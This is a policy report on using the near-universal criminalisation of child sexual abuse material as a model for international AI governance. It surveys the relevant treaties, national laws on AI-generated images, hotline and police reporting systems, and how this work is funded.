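# Universally banned online content as a starting point for international AI governance

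## What it means to start from content that every country bans

Governments disagree about most of what to do about artificial intelligence (AI), including which risks are serious, who should pay to reduce them, and whether any outside body should have a say over the companies that build the most capable models. Few of the rules they have written so far are binding. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union and Kenya. Sixteen covered at least three of the four subjects studied (risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law.

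Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is mostly outside this disagreement. The term covers images, video or other content that depicts the sexual abuse or exploitation of a person under 18. Nearly every state makes it a crime, including states that disagree about almost everything else about the internet. Governments, companies and charities have spent three decades building treaties, shared databases and police networks to fight it. The hope is that states that already cooperate against CSAM would extend that cooperation to the AI models that can produce it, and later to AI dangers unrelated to images.

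Schwab and colleagues note that whether a model can generate sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer decides on before release, while the material can appear wherever the model is available. A ban on the content therefore leads fairly directly to the questions of how companies build models and which government can make them build differently.

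### Four layers of agreement

Consensus-prohibited content is content that nearly all states make a crime and nearly all large companies remove, whatever their politics. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the standard example, and it is hard to name many others. Terrorist propaganda does not qualify. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, explained that states have no agreed definition of it, whereas publishing child abuse imagery is not lawful in any context.

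Even for CSAM, "every country bans it" combines four claims: that countries condemn it morally, criminalize it, define it the same way, and enforce their laws against it. Agreement is weaker on each of these than on the one before.

Condemnation is close to universal and costs a government nothing. For criminal law there is a count. The International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children (ICMEC), a charity, has reviewed national laws every few years since 2006 against five criteria, and the tenth edition of ICMEC's *Child Sexual Abuse Material*, from 2023, covers 196 countries. Together with a second summary from ICMEC, it gives these totals:

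| What the country's law does | Countries | Share of 196 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals specifically with CSAM in some way | 186 | 95% |
| Criminalises simple possession | 140 | 71% |
| Meets at least four of the five criteria | 138 | 70% |
| Defines CSAM | 125 | 64% |
| Requires internet providers to report it | 32 | 16% |

The totals are approximate. For example, ICMEC puts the number of countries that have passed or improved such laws since 2006 at 150 in one summary and 156 in another. The trend is clearer, though. ICMEC judged the laws of 27 countries sufficient in 2006, 118 in 2018 and 138 in 2023. The consensus in criminal law is therefore recent, and it developed country by country.

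Practitioners find gaps between national definitions. INHOPE (2024) is the international network of hotlines, which take reports of illegal content, assess them and ask hosts to remove the material. It works across 50 legal jurisdictions and reports that member countries classify some material differently. The disputed cases are borderline ones, such as computer-generated images and pictures of adults who appear to be minors. Even for the core material, private staff rather than judges often decide what is illegal. CDT observed that no court has ruled on most of the images in the database that US companies use for blocking.

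Enforcement is weaker still. MLex's *EU hosts 63% of world's CSAM webpages, IWF says in 2025 report* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline, traced 63 percent of the webpages with child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in its 2025 report to servers in the European Union, where every member state criminalises the material. The foundation's chief executive, Kerry Smith, blamed the lack of a clear EU legal framework. The share must also depend on where hosting companies are concentrated and which pages the hotline finds, so it is a poor measure of how hard European police work. But it is still good evidence that criminalising the material is not enough to remove it from servers.

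### Nadelmann's account of global bans

Political scientists use the term "prohibition regime" for a set of international rules and habits by which states jointly outlaw an activity and help each other suppress it. The classic account, *Global prohibition regimes* (Nadelmann, 1990), compares the bans on piracy, slavery, counterfeiting, drug trafficking, aircraft hijacking and the killing of endangered animals, and identifies two main reasons why such regimes form. The first is practical, since a state acting alone, or with one partner, cannot catch criminals who operate across borders. The second is moral and emotional, and includes religious belief, compassion, fear, prejudice and the urge to convert others.

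Most of these bans, in Nadelmann's telling, went through the same four or five stages:

1. Most societies regard the activity as legal, at least under certain conditions and towards certain people, and states are often its main sponsors.
2. Legal scholars, religious groups and other campaigners redefine it as an evil, and open government involvement slowly loses its legitimacy.
3. The campaigners press all states to criminalise it and to write conventions.
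4. Criminal law and police action against it spread across much of the world, with international institutions in a coordinating role.
5. In some cases the activity shrinks until it persists only on a small scale and in obscure places.

Piracy and slavery came closest to the last stage. CSAM, on ICMEC's counts, is well into the fourth.

Whether a ban gets from the fourth stage to the fifth depends on more than commitment and money. Nadelmann put at least as much weight on how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement, which new technology can increase or reduce. Bans are hardest to enforce on activities that need few resources and no special skill, that are easy to hide, that nobody involved will report, and for which demand is strong and has no ready substitute. Drugs meet all of these conditions. A World Bank paper notes that every national government accepts the core principle of drug control,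 and that 180 states had joined the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs by 2005. Few bans have had more agreement behind them, yet drugs are still sold nearly everywhere.

CSAM and open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, alter and run without the maker's control, are hard to control because their files are easy to copy and hide. Training the largest models is different because it requires scarce chips, specialists and a great deal of electricity. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report on nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, similarly found that effective governance has mostly focused on physical assets and that non-physical ones are far harder to control.

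Nadelmann also asked why only some universally condemned acts become the subject of a global regime. Nearly everyone condemns incest and cannibalism, yet no treaty system exists to suppress them. Nadelmann concluded that the bans that go global typically mirror the criminal laws of the states that dominate international society, and that they target activities that cross borders in some way. The scale of the harm does not determine which bans go global. States gave an international body a large budget and real powers against drug trafficking but created nothing comparable for the illicit trade in small arms, which kills on a similar scale. For AI, this suggests that a ban is most likely where the United States and China already have one at home. A ban on AI-generated abuse imagery comes much closer to meeting that condition than a cap on model capabilities.

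*Defining Crimes in a Global Age* (2020), an article on how criminal law spreads between countries, raises a fair objection to the whole approach. It argues that work in Nadelmann's tradition counts visible signs of treaty membership and neglects how differently states carry treaties out. It also faults this work for treating the state as a single actor, and looks instead at the officials, professionals and campaigners who reshape a norm as they apply it. It does credit the tradition for emphasizing power. Andreas and Nadelmann's *Policing the Globe* (2008), which extended the 1990 argument, gives the United States a leading part in exporting its own models of crime control. I think the objection applies more to stage four than to the other stages, because the summary "most countries have a law" leaves out the detail shown in the table above.

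### Chesterman's step from outlawed activities to AI

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2021) looked for lessons for AI in how states have outlawed products such as weapons and drugs, and activities such as slavery and child sex tourism. Laws against child sex tourism are relevant to AI because they address harm across borders, commonly by letting a state prosecute its own residents for abuse they commit abroad. Chesterman expects harmful AI systems to cross borders too, and thinks it may prove impossible to link some of them to any jurisdiction.

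He starts from the weakness of international law. Negotiations that require consensus take years or decades and drift towards the lowest common denominator, so he considers comprehensive global regulation of AI unrealistic and probably undesirable. He proposes that states instead agree on a few red lines (uses or behaviours of AI that would be banned outright) and limit international regulation to those. His most obvious candidates are weaponised and uncontainable AI. He also suggests requiring that every AI system's conduct be traceable to an entity with a presence in at least one state. Global action, he writes, "is easiest when the goal is both narrow and shared", and he contrasts the successful effort to protect the ozone layer with the slow progress on climate change.

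Chesterman names three problems that make international law fail even when the political will exists: there is no agreement on the norm, the conduct can't be attributed to anyone, or the consequences are too weak to matter. CSAM easily avoids the first problem but not the other two. Proposals for AI red lines have multiplied since 2023, but most still face all three.

He models the institution itself, a hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency, on a different precedent, the International Atomic Energy Agency. The nuclear agency rests on a bargain in which states get help with peaceful uses and accept checks that they are not building weapons. A ban on abuse imagery needs no such bargain, because no government wants the material or gives anything up by forbidding it. Governments do want powerful AI. This is probably the largest difference between the two problems, and it limits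 how far lessons from a content ban apply to limits on capability.

### Three ways a ban can be a starting point

People who propose starting with an agreed ban may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A ban can be a **template** when people copy its institutions for another problem. According to Just Security, an online forum on law and security, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube created a shared database of hashes for terrorist content in December 2016. A hash is a short code computed from a file that lets a company recognise the file again without storing or viewing it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, traces the design to PhotoDNA, the matching technology that companies already used against CSAM, and says the database's promoters explicitly cited PhotoDNA's success. The copied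 design worked technically, but companies had no agreed definition of terrorism to use with it. The essay describes a pattern in which concerns about human rights give way each time because the threat is serious and the new domain is supposedly narrow.

AI rules already build on older ones in this way. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology, and that incident reports go through channels set up for other purposes. The drawback is that the scope of the old rules determines who has duties, usually the businesses that use a model and seldom the company that built it.

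A ban can also be a **first clause**, when one agreement opens with it and later adds harder subjects. Nuclear arms control is a loose example, spread over several treaties. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, but not underground. The non-proliferation treaty followed in 1968. A ban on all tests opened for signature only in 1996, 33 years after the first treaty, and has never entered into force. Vermeer lists all three among the efforts to govern nuclear technology. Their order fits the idea of a first clause but does not prove that the early treaty caused the later ones.

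Starting from a universal ban can also create a working relationship, when cooperation on the ban builds contacts, skills and trust that people then use elsewhere. Interpol started a standing working party on offences against minors in 1992, which included officers from 29 countries, according to an early account from the Computer Crime Research Center. The same account describes Operation Starburst, in the mid-1990s, as the first major international operation against people trading child sexual abuse images over the internet. Officers who had met through one case could telephone each other about the next. It is much harder to show whether such contacts carry over to subjects on which their governments are rivals.

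Unlike the template, this third route needs no new organisation, which may be an advantage. *International AI Institutions*, the Institute for Law & AI's literature review of 49 proposals, warns that plans modelled on decades-old bodies often underestimate how much states now prefer to extend existing norms and adapt existing institutions.

### What makes AI safety agreements hard

All three routes face the same obstacles. AI changes faster than diplomats negotiate. The United States and China build most of the strongest models and regard each other as rivals, so each fears that restraint will give the other an advantage. AI companies make money from the capabilities that an agreement would restrict, whereas no lawful business depends on CSAM. It is also hard to verify that parties to an agreement are complying, because most of the evidence about what a model can do is held by its maker.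 Researchers at Chatham House, whose work Schwab and colleagues summarise, conclude that meaningful global coordination will stay blocked while firms hold that data, rivalry rules out binding commitments and institutions lack enforcement power. They expect an opening only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where states can build on existing institutions. The networks against CSAM already exist, which is perhaps the best argument for taking them seriously.

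The bans also take a form that doesn't match much of AI safety, which is about what systems can do. In the twenty jurisdictions, prohibitions address what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. CSAM law also targets conduct, since it punishes people for making, sharing or keeping something. A rule against conduct applies only once somebody has done the harm.

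### Four questions for every case

Bans can be compared by how their makers defined what was banned, who paid for the work, how the bans were enforced, and where they failed.

Without a definition, the template can be extended to almost any content. Reports need trained people to read them, and a government can pass a law without funding any analysts. Enforcement of the ban on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depends on national police and companies. It rarely requires one state to inspect another, though an agreement on dangerous AI might. Where the system breaks down matters most to anyone who hopes to reuse its institutions. A vague text needs better drafting and an empty budget needs a donor, but more signatures on the treaty will not help much if the activity is too easy to hide.

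## The treaties that define child sexual abuse material

Before 2000 no treaty defined child sexual abuse material. The 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child obliges governments to protect children from exploitation in pornography, but it leaves each country to decide what that means. Governments held their first world congress on the commercial sexual exploitation of children in Stockholm in 1996, and over the next eleven years they wrote definitions into three treaties, all of which use the older term "child pornography". All three definitions cover photographs and films of real children being abused. The treaties differ on pictures that show no real child, on private possession and on teenagers who photograph themselves, and two of them let members opt out on these points.

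### Three definitions in seven years

Article 2 of the *Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, which the UN General Assembly adopted in May 2000, covers "any representation, by whatever means" of a child in real or simulated explicit sexual activity, and any representation of a child's sexual parts for primarily sexual purposes. The definition is not limited to pictures, so it can include text and sound. The protocol sets no age, but its parent convention counts everyone under 18 as a child unless national law makes them an adult sooner.

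The protocol is weakest on possession. Article 3 requires states to punish possession only when the material is meant for distribution or sale, so a state can comply without banning possession for private use. The definition also does not explicitly cover depictions of children who do not exist. In 2019, the UN committee that monitors the protocol urged states to close both gaps, but its guidelines are not binding.

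The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, went further eighteen months after the protocol with its *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention. Article 9 covers only visual material and only conduct that involves computers, but its definition is more exact. It lists three kinds of image: a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct, "a person appearing to be a minor" doing so, and "realistic images representing a minor" doing so. According to the accompanying report, realistic images include altered photographs and entirely computer-generated pictures. The report supports banning images with no real child in them because offenders can use them to persuade children to take part in abuse, and because they help to sustain a subculture that favours it.

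The Council of Europe (2007) returned to the subject in the Lanzarote Convention, which deals with the sexual abuse of children in general. Article 20 drops the requirement that a computer be involved. It also creates an offence of knowingly gaining access to the material online, which matters because someone who only streams a video may never possess a file. Its definition does not mention non-existent children, but an opt-out clause lets states exempt the production and possession of "realistic images of a non-existent child", which implies that the definition covers those images.

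| | Optional Protocol (2000) | Budapest, Article 9 (2001) | Lanzarote, Article 20 (2007) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | Under 18, unless national law sets adulthood earlier | Under 18, but a state may lower the limit to 16 | Under 18 |
| Form | Any representation | Visual only | Visual only |
| Simulated acts | Yes | Yes, on the drafters' explanation | Yes |
| Images of no real child | No express wording | Yes, if realistic | Yes, by implication from the opt-out |
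| Possession | Only with a view to distribution or sale | Yes | Yes, and knowing access online |
| Intent | No general wording | Intentional and "without right"; production only if for distribution by computer | Intentional and "without right" |
| Parties | 178 (October 2022) | 82 (June 2026) | 48 (June 2026) |

The figure for the protocol comes from WordDisk's encyclopedia article *Optional Protocol on the Sale of Children, Child Prostitution and Child Pornography*. The other two come from the Council of Europe's factsheet *AI-generated child sexual exploitation and sexual abuse material* (2026). Any country may join either of the Council's conventions, but China, India and Russia have not joined the Budapest Convention, and the 48 parties to Lanzarote are the Council's members plus Russia and Tunisia.

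The protocol has the loosest text and by far the widest membership, which includes the United States, China and Russia. The United States ratified it in 2002 but has never ratified the parent convention on children's rights. This is modest evidence for starting with a short treaty about the worst abuse rather than a broad one.

### What states opted out of, and why

The two European conventions contain lists of permitted reservations, by which a state can join while excluding part of a duty. The Budapest list is generous. A state may decline to punish people who procure or possess the material, and it may drop the categories of apparent minors and realistic images altogether, so that even distributing such images falls outside its duty. The Lanzarote opt-outs are narrower:

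- A state may exempt producing and possessing images of a non-existent child, but not distributing them.
- It may exempt images that teenagers above the age of consent make and keep themselves, with their consent and only for private use.
- It may decline to punish online access.

Neither convention lets a state exempt the distribution of images that show the sexual abuse of a real child under 16.

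Overheid.nl's *Convention on Cybercrime*, the Dutch government's register for the treaty, lists the states that used the Budapest opt-outs. Andorra, Argentina, Chile and Peru excluded both apparent minors and realistic images. Hungary, Denmark and Montenegro excluded only apparent minors. Denmark and Montenegro also exempted possession where the person shown had consented and was at least 15 (in Denmark) or 14 (in Montenegro). Iceland excluded both categories in 2007 but withdrew the exclusion in 2012, and Argentina withdrew a partial reservation on possession five weeks after making it.

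Fewer states opted out of parts of the Lanzarote Convention. According to the entries in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Convention on the Protection of Children against Sexual Exploitation*, eight of the 48 parties used an opt-out in Article 20. The most common exemption, used by six states, was for teenagers' private images. Only Germany, Hungary and Russia exempted images of a non-existent child.

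Some reservations have reasons other than disagreement about the crime. Australia limited its jurisdiction over offences committed abroad because its federal parliament lacks a general power to legislate on child pornography, which the Australian states also handle. But Peru and Germany gave reasons of principle. Peru explained that its law protects the sexual freedom and integrity of minors, and that no minor takes part in making these images. Germany argued that making or keeping images of a child who does not exist, with no intent to distribute them, is not sufficiently connected to any interest the law protects.

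Both governments treat the crime as an injury to a particular child. The Budapest drafters thought the images were also dangerous because of what viewers may do next. Photographs of real abuse are criminal under either theory, so nobody had to choose between them until someone proposed to ban pictures without a victim. Diplomats who draft a ban on some use of AI should likewise expect that states may agree on the central case for different reasons, and that those reasons will matter in borderline cases.

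### The United States and virtual images

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended US federal law to any image that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, wording close to that of Article 9 of the Budapest Convention. The Supreme Court heard argument in a challenge to the act, *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, less than a month before the convention opened for signature, and decided the case in April 2002.

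The Court had ruled in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that states could ban child sexual abuse material even when it was not legally obscene, because its production requires the abuse of a child and its circulation prolongs the harm. Justice Anthony Kennedy, for the majority, held that this reasoning did not extend to images made without a child, because these record no crime and their production creates no victim. The government had three further arguments:

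- Offenders might use such images to seduce children. Kennedy replied that they might also use cartoons, video games and candy, which nobody would ban for that reason.
- The images might encourage viewers to commit abuse. Kennedy held that a tendency to encourage crime at some indefinite time is not enough to justify banning speech.
- Good computer images might make it impossible to prove that a real photograph is real. Kennedy answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

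The first two are essentially the reasons the Budapest drafters had given. The Court struck down the provision, along with another on material advertised as child pornography. It did not rule on altered pictures of identifiable real children, because the challengers had not contested that part of the law.

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but wrote separately about the third argument. The government could not point to any defendant who had been acquitted by claiming that an image was computer-generated. Thomas thought a narrower ban might be constitutional if technology ever made that defence work. Generative AI challenges this part of *Ashcroft* more than any other.

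Congress responded to the ruling with the PROTECT Act of April 2003. The Act covered computer-generated images "indistinguishable from" images of a real minor, but let defendants escape conviction on some charges by proving that no actual minor was involved. It also created a separate offence for obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, including drawings and cartoons, whether or not the child exists. This offence is constitutionally safer, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. However, the Court had held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley* to dismiss a possession charge against a man accused of making such images with an AI generator. The charges of producing and distributing them went ahead, and the government appealed against the dismissal.

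The United States joined the Budapest Convention in 2006 but reserved the right to apply the categories covering people who appear to be minors and realistic images of minors only as far as its Constitution allows. Many of the leading AI developers are therefore based in a country that accepts the shared definition but limits how it applies to computer-generated images.

### Japan, possession and drawings

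Japan passed a law in 1999 against making, selling and distributing child pornography, but the law did not punish people who kept the material for themselves. When Japan ratified the Budapest Convention in July 2012, it used all four opt-outs in Article 9(4), which cover procuring, possession, people who appear to be minors, and realistic images, except where its 1999 law already created an offence.

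In June 2014 the Diet banned possession of child sexual abuse material for the purpose of satisfying one's sexual interest, with a penalty of up to a year in prison or a fine of up to one million yen. It gave owners a year to dispose of what they had, so nobody faced punishment until July 2015. Japan was the last G7 country to make possession a crime, fifteen years after its first law. Disputes over the ban's scope delayed it more than opposition to the ban itself. Critics feared that police would prosecute people who had received files unknowingly, so the offence depends on the owner's purpose. Publishers and artists objected to extending the ban to manga and animation, and legislators left drawings out. They also dropped an earlier bill's clause ordering a study of whether such works lead to crimes against children.

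The Japanese law still applies only to depictions of real children, though prosecutors can use the general ban on obscenity against some depictions of purely invented characters. In 2020 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an artist who had made computer images from photographs of a real girl. Japan has not withdrawn its 2012 reservation.

### How long national laws took to catch up

ICMEC's successive reviews are the best measure of the delay between a treaty and the national laws that implement it. ICMEC counts a country's law as sufficient if it meets at least four of the review's five criteria.

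| Edition | Countries with sufficient law | Countries with no specific law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | 27 | 95 |
| 2008 | 29 | 93 |
| 2010 | 45 | 89 |
| 2012 | 69 | 53 |
| 2016 | 82 | 35 |
| 2018 | 118 | 16 |
| 2023 | 138 | 10 |

The early editions covered 184 and then 187 countries, compared with 196 today, but this makes little difference to the trend. Some of the larger increases may come from better research into existing statutes as well as from new statutes. When ICMEC published the first edition, the Optional Protocol had been in force for four years, and about half the countries reviewed still had no specific law. The share of the world's countries with sufficient laws did not exceed half until between 2016 and 2018, sixteen to eighteen years after the General Assembly adopted the protocol.

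Ratification is also a poor guide to the content of national law. The protocol had 178 parties in 2022, but a year later ICMEC found only 140 countries that punished simple possession and 125 that defined the material. The protocol's weak wording partly explains the gap on possession, but the gap on definitions is hard to excuse.

Countries moved at this pace on a crime that no government defends. If AI laws spread as slowly, half the world's countries would have put a treaty adopted in 2027 into national law by about 2044. The comparison is a little unfair, since a few governments would matter far more for AI than the rest, but it suggests that a treaty that works only through national criminal law is too slow for governing AI.

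### Do the old definitions cover AI-generated images?

On 2 June 2026 the committees that oversee the Budapest and Lanzarote conventions met in joint session for the first time and adopted the Council of Europe's *Joint statement on AI-generated or altered child sexual exploitation or sexual abuse* (2026). The committees concluded that Article 9 and Article 20 already cover AI-generated material, both altered pictures of a real child and fully synthetic pictures of a child who does not exist, because the wording does not depend on a particular technology. Police can therefore use the conventions' powers in AI cases, for example to have a company preserve stored data for up to ninety days while they seek its disclosure.

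The committees also encouraged states to review whether their reservations "remain appropriate" now that AI has made such images more realistic and more numerous. Two years earlier, the Lanzarote committee alone had been more direct, asking states to consider removing their reservations on images of non-existent children (Council of Europe, 2024). The softer wording in 2026 may reflect the wider membership of the cybercrime committee, which includes the United States and Japan.

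Another lawyer, Bechrakis, argued in *Synthetic Abuse, Real Harm* (February 2026) that no international instrument on child abuse material expressly covers AI-generated content, and that the Lanzarote opt-out lets national laws diverge further. She wants a treaty that specifically includes such content, extends liability to developers and platforms, and requires safeguards in the design of their products. In the same month, UNICEF, the UN children's agency, asked governments to cover the material explicitly in their criminal laws, according to CADE's *UNICEF calls for criminalisation of AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026).

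On the text of the Budapest Convention the committees have the better argument. "Realistic images representing a minor" plainly describes the output of an image generator, and the drafters had fully computer-generated pictures in mind in 2001. The Optional Protocol is less clear, and for the many countries that have joined only the protocol Bechrakis is closer to the truth. (The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, has its own offences on this material.)

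Prosecutors also need a national statute to convict anyone, and a statement by two committees does not amend a statute or cancel a reservation. According to a heading in the Council of Europe's *Technology-facilitated child sexual abuse* (2026), prosecutions for AI-generated material "do not require new national legislation", but this can only be true in countries whose laws already implement the articles in full. In other countries, the exceptions can also obstruct foreign investigators. Argentina, Chile, Japan and Peru have all excluded realistic images to some degree and, according to Overheid.nl, reserved a right to refuse certain requests for help when the conduct is not a crime under their own law. Police who trace fully synthetic images to a server in one of these countries could have no right to obtain the data.

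The most important gap for AI governance is that the Budapest Convention criminalises tools for hacking but not tools for generating child sexual abuse material. Article 6 makes it a crime to produce or distribute a computer program designed primarily for hacking, if the person intends someone to use it that way. It applies only to the offences of illegal access, interception and interference in Articles 2 to 5. The drafters did not extend it to the abuse material offences in Article 9, perhaps because in 2001 nobody sold a program whose main purpose was to generate such images. Someone who supplies an AI model intending to help others make the material could still be guilty of aiding the offence under Article 11. A developer who releases a model without adequate safeguards, but without that intent, commits no offence under the convention.

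The committees suggested in June that states consider holding service providers accountable when their tools enable people to generate the material and lack reasonable safety measures. The two treaties their statement covers punish what people do with images, while this recommendation is about how companies build products. EU legislators have since gone some way towards making it law. The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines* describes their provisional agreement to criminalise designing or adapting AI systems to produce the material.

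## Hotlines, police databases and who pays for them

A treaty can oblige a state to make CSAM a crime, but charities, companies and police units do the work of finding the images, removing them from servers and identifying the children. Most of these groups started without a treaty. They run two systems. Hotlines deal mainly with pages on the open web, and their first aim is to get the material removed. The CyberTipline, which the US charity National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) operates, deals mainly with companies' reports about their own users, and its first purpose is to give police a lead.

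### How a hotline report travels

Suppose that someone in Ireland comes across an abuse image on a forum whose server is in the Netherlands, and reports it to the Irish Internet Hotline. The report then goes through roughly these steps:

1. An analyst in Ireland looks at the page and decides whether the image is illegal.
2. If it is, the analyst traces the server that holds the file and finds that it is Dutch.
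3. The Irish hotline enters the web address in ICCAM, a database that the hotline network INHOPE runs and that INTERPOL, the international police organisation, also uses.
4. The Dutch hotline checks the image against Dutch law, then tells the Dutch police and the hosting company.
5. The company deletes the file.
6. Police check whether anyone has already identified the child. If nobody has, they search the image for clues to where it was made.

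The second assessment, in step 4, is needed because national definitions differ on borderline images. Most hotlines cannot order a company to do anything. Their notices work because a host that knows about illegal material and leaves it online usually becomes liable under its own country's law. The hotline system therefore relies on the national criminal laws that the treaties call for, although the treaties did not create the system.

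Reports from other hotlines can make up much of a hotline's work. The Irish hotline processed 61,317 reports in 2025, its highest total, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ attributed the growth mainly to ICCAM, the system hotlines use to exchange reports.

INHOPE began in 1999, according to *A record number of two and a half million URLs*, a notice from NMHH, Hungary's media regulator. By the end of 2025, INHOPE had 57 hotlines in 52 countries. Hotlines exchanged 4,781,125 suspected records (single images or videos) through ICCAM that year, up from 1,055,210 in 2024, according to INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025*. They confirmed 3,235,179 of the 2025 records as illegal.

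Those totals are a poor guide to how much material is online. Bulgaria processed 72 percent of the 2025 records, or about 3.4 million, nearly as many as the whole increase over 2024, so one hotline's searching could explain most of the jump. The Hungarian notice also gives 2.5 million web addresses for 2024, more than twice INHOPE's later figure for that year, so the two figures may measure different things.

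The best documented member is the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity near Cambridge incorporated in August 1997. In 2025 the IWF assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed that 311,610 of them contained CSAM or led to it, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. In 2024, 63 percent of such reports came from the IWF's own analysts, who search the web for the material, according to its *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts* (2025).

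Only 987 of the 291,273 reports that the IWF confirmed in 2024, or 0.34 percent, involved material on British hosts. This suggests that a well-funded hotline with cooperative companies can nearly clear the material from servers in its own country. The worldwide total may not fall, however, because the same files can move to a host elsewhere.

### The US duty to report

Companies see much more of the material than hotlines do, because people exchange it through accounts on their services. Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, a US company that becomes aware of suspected CSAM on its services must report it to the CyberTipline, but does not have to look for it. In 2024, the REPORT Act extended this duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes.

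Congress had the reports sent to an existing organization, NCMEC, which dates from 1984 and also helps to find missing children. NCMEC launched the CyberTipline in 1998. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the tipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million files, and companies sent 99 percent of the reports.

A company's report may include the file, details of the user's account and some indication of the user's location. NCMEC's staff and software compare the files with known images (see the next section), label new ones, and try to work out which country the report concerns. According to Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, US cases go mostly to the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, regional police units that may investigate a report, close it or pass it to local officers. For cases abroad, NCMEC has links with police in 170 countries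 and territories, and INTERPOL passes reports to some countries where NCMEC has no links.

In 2025, 77 percent of the reports concerned users outside the United States, 9 percent concerned users inside it, and the origin of the rest was unknown. The US statute did not need other governments' agreement, and it has become the closest thing to a worldwide reporting duty because the companies it covers have users almost everywhere. Of the more than 2,000 companies registered to report, 23 percent are based outside the United States and registered voluntarily.

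This is probably the most promising precedent for AI in the CSAM system. A few companies in a few countries develop the strongest AI models, and people use them nearly everywhere. If the United States required its developers to report certain kinds of dangerous use to one body, that body would soon hold information about users around the world, without a treaty. Other governments would then depend on an American institution for the information, as they do now for CSAM, and they might accept this less readily for cyberattacks or weapons. The requirement would also miss dangerous use of open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because the developer doesn't see that use.

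### INTERPOL's image database

Police who seize a computer or receive a report often have an image of a child but don't know who or where the child is. INTERPOL's International Child Sexual Exploitation database lets investigators check whether colleagues elsewhere have already identified the victim, and compare images that may come from the same place. It holds more than six million images and videos, according to INTERPOL's *Innovation*, and police in 72 countries can use it.

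INTERPOL (2026) credits the database with helping to identify 65,181 victims and 26,840 offenders in 75 countries between its launch in 2011 and 31 July 2026. Nearly 5,800 of the victims were identified in the first seven months of 2026. These are INTERPOL's own figures, and "helped identify" can mean anything from a decisive match to a small contribution. Still, the number of victims identified is a more important measure than the number of reports, because police can now try to protect each of those children.

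INTERPOL also coordinates joint operations between countries on such cases. INTERPOL's *65 victims identified, 60 arrests in year-long child sexual abuse operation* (2026) describes Operation Eclipse, in which police from nine countries in North America, Central America and the Caribbean worked from February 2025 to January 2026. They focused on identifying victims and reopened old unsolved cases. Most of the 65 children they identified were between 5 and 13 years old.

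When 72 of INTERPOL's 196 member countries were connected to the database, police in the other 124, nearly two-thirds, had no access. Almost all of those 124 countries outlaw the material, but passing a law does not provide the trained officers and secure equipment that access requires.

### Where the money comes from

| Body | Size | Main payers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NCMEC | $64.5 million revenue (2024) | US government, about 78% |
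| Safe Online, a grant-making fund | Nearly $15 million invested (2025) | Governments, foundations and companies |
| IWF | £7.05 million income (year to March 2025) | Member companies, 69%; Nominet, 11%; UK Home Office, 7% |
| WeProtect Global Alliance | €0.84 million total assets (end of 2024) | Donors |

NCMEC reported revenue of $64.5 million in its 2024 tax filing, which Siviq republishes. Its federal audit record for the same year, available as ProcurementExpress' *Audit 358767*, lists $50.3 million from government contracts and grants. Most of the federal money appears to come through one award. In September 2025 the Justice Department invited an application for up to $43.0 million, and only NCMEC was eligible to apply, according to HigherGov's *OJJDP FY25 National Center for Missing and Exploited Children* (2025). The money also pays for NCMEC's work on missing children, so the CyberTipline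 costs less than these totals.

Member companies provide most of the IWF's money. Its 210 members paid £4.86 million in subscriptions in the year to March 2025, an average of about £23,000 each. Nominet, which runs the .uk domain registry, gave £795,000 in grants and the Home Office gave £526,000. A council of members elects three of the IWF's eleven trustees, and the chair and six others are independent.

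The IWF has campaigned for stricter rules even though it depends on company fees. Its chair, Catherine Brown, wrote in the 2025 accounts that it would keep pressing the government and Ofcom, the British regulator, to be "more ambitious". Its members also get services they need, such as lists of known images to block. An AI safety body could use the same model if it had something that developers wanted to buy, but the model would be harder to defend if the body also had to judge whether its largest members' products were safe to release.

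The European Union helps to fund hotlines in its member states through its digital programmes, and INHOPE says that its work depends on "stable, diversified support" from industry, national governments and the EU. Such grants can leave a hotline with a deficit. The IWF spent £85,663 on an EU project called ProTech during the year but recorded no income from it, and its trustees expect to recover the shortfall.

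Safe Online makes grants for projects against online child abuse, mostly in countries that could not otherwise pay for them. The British government was its founding donor, pledging about £40 million from the aid budget. In 2025 Safe Online put nearly $15 million into projects, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Some of its money also went to the IWF, and it paid for an independent evaluation of the IWF's reporting portals.

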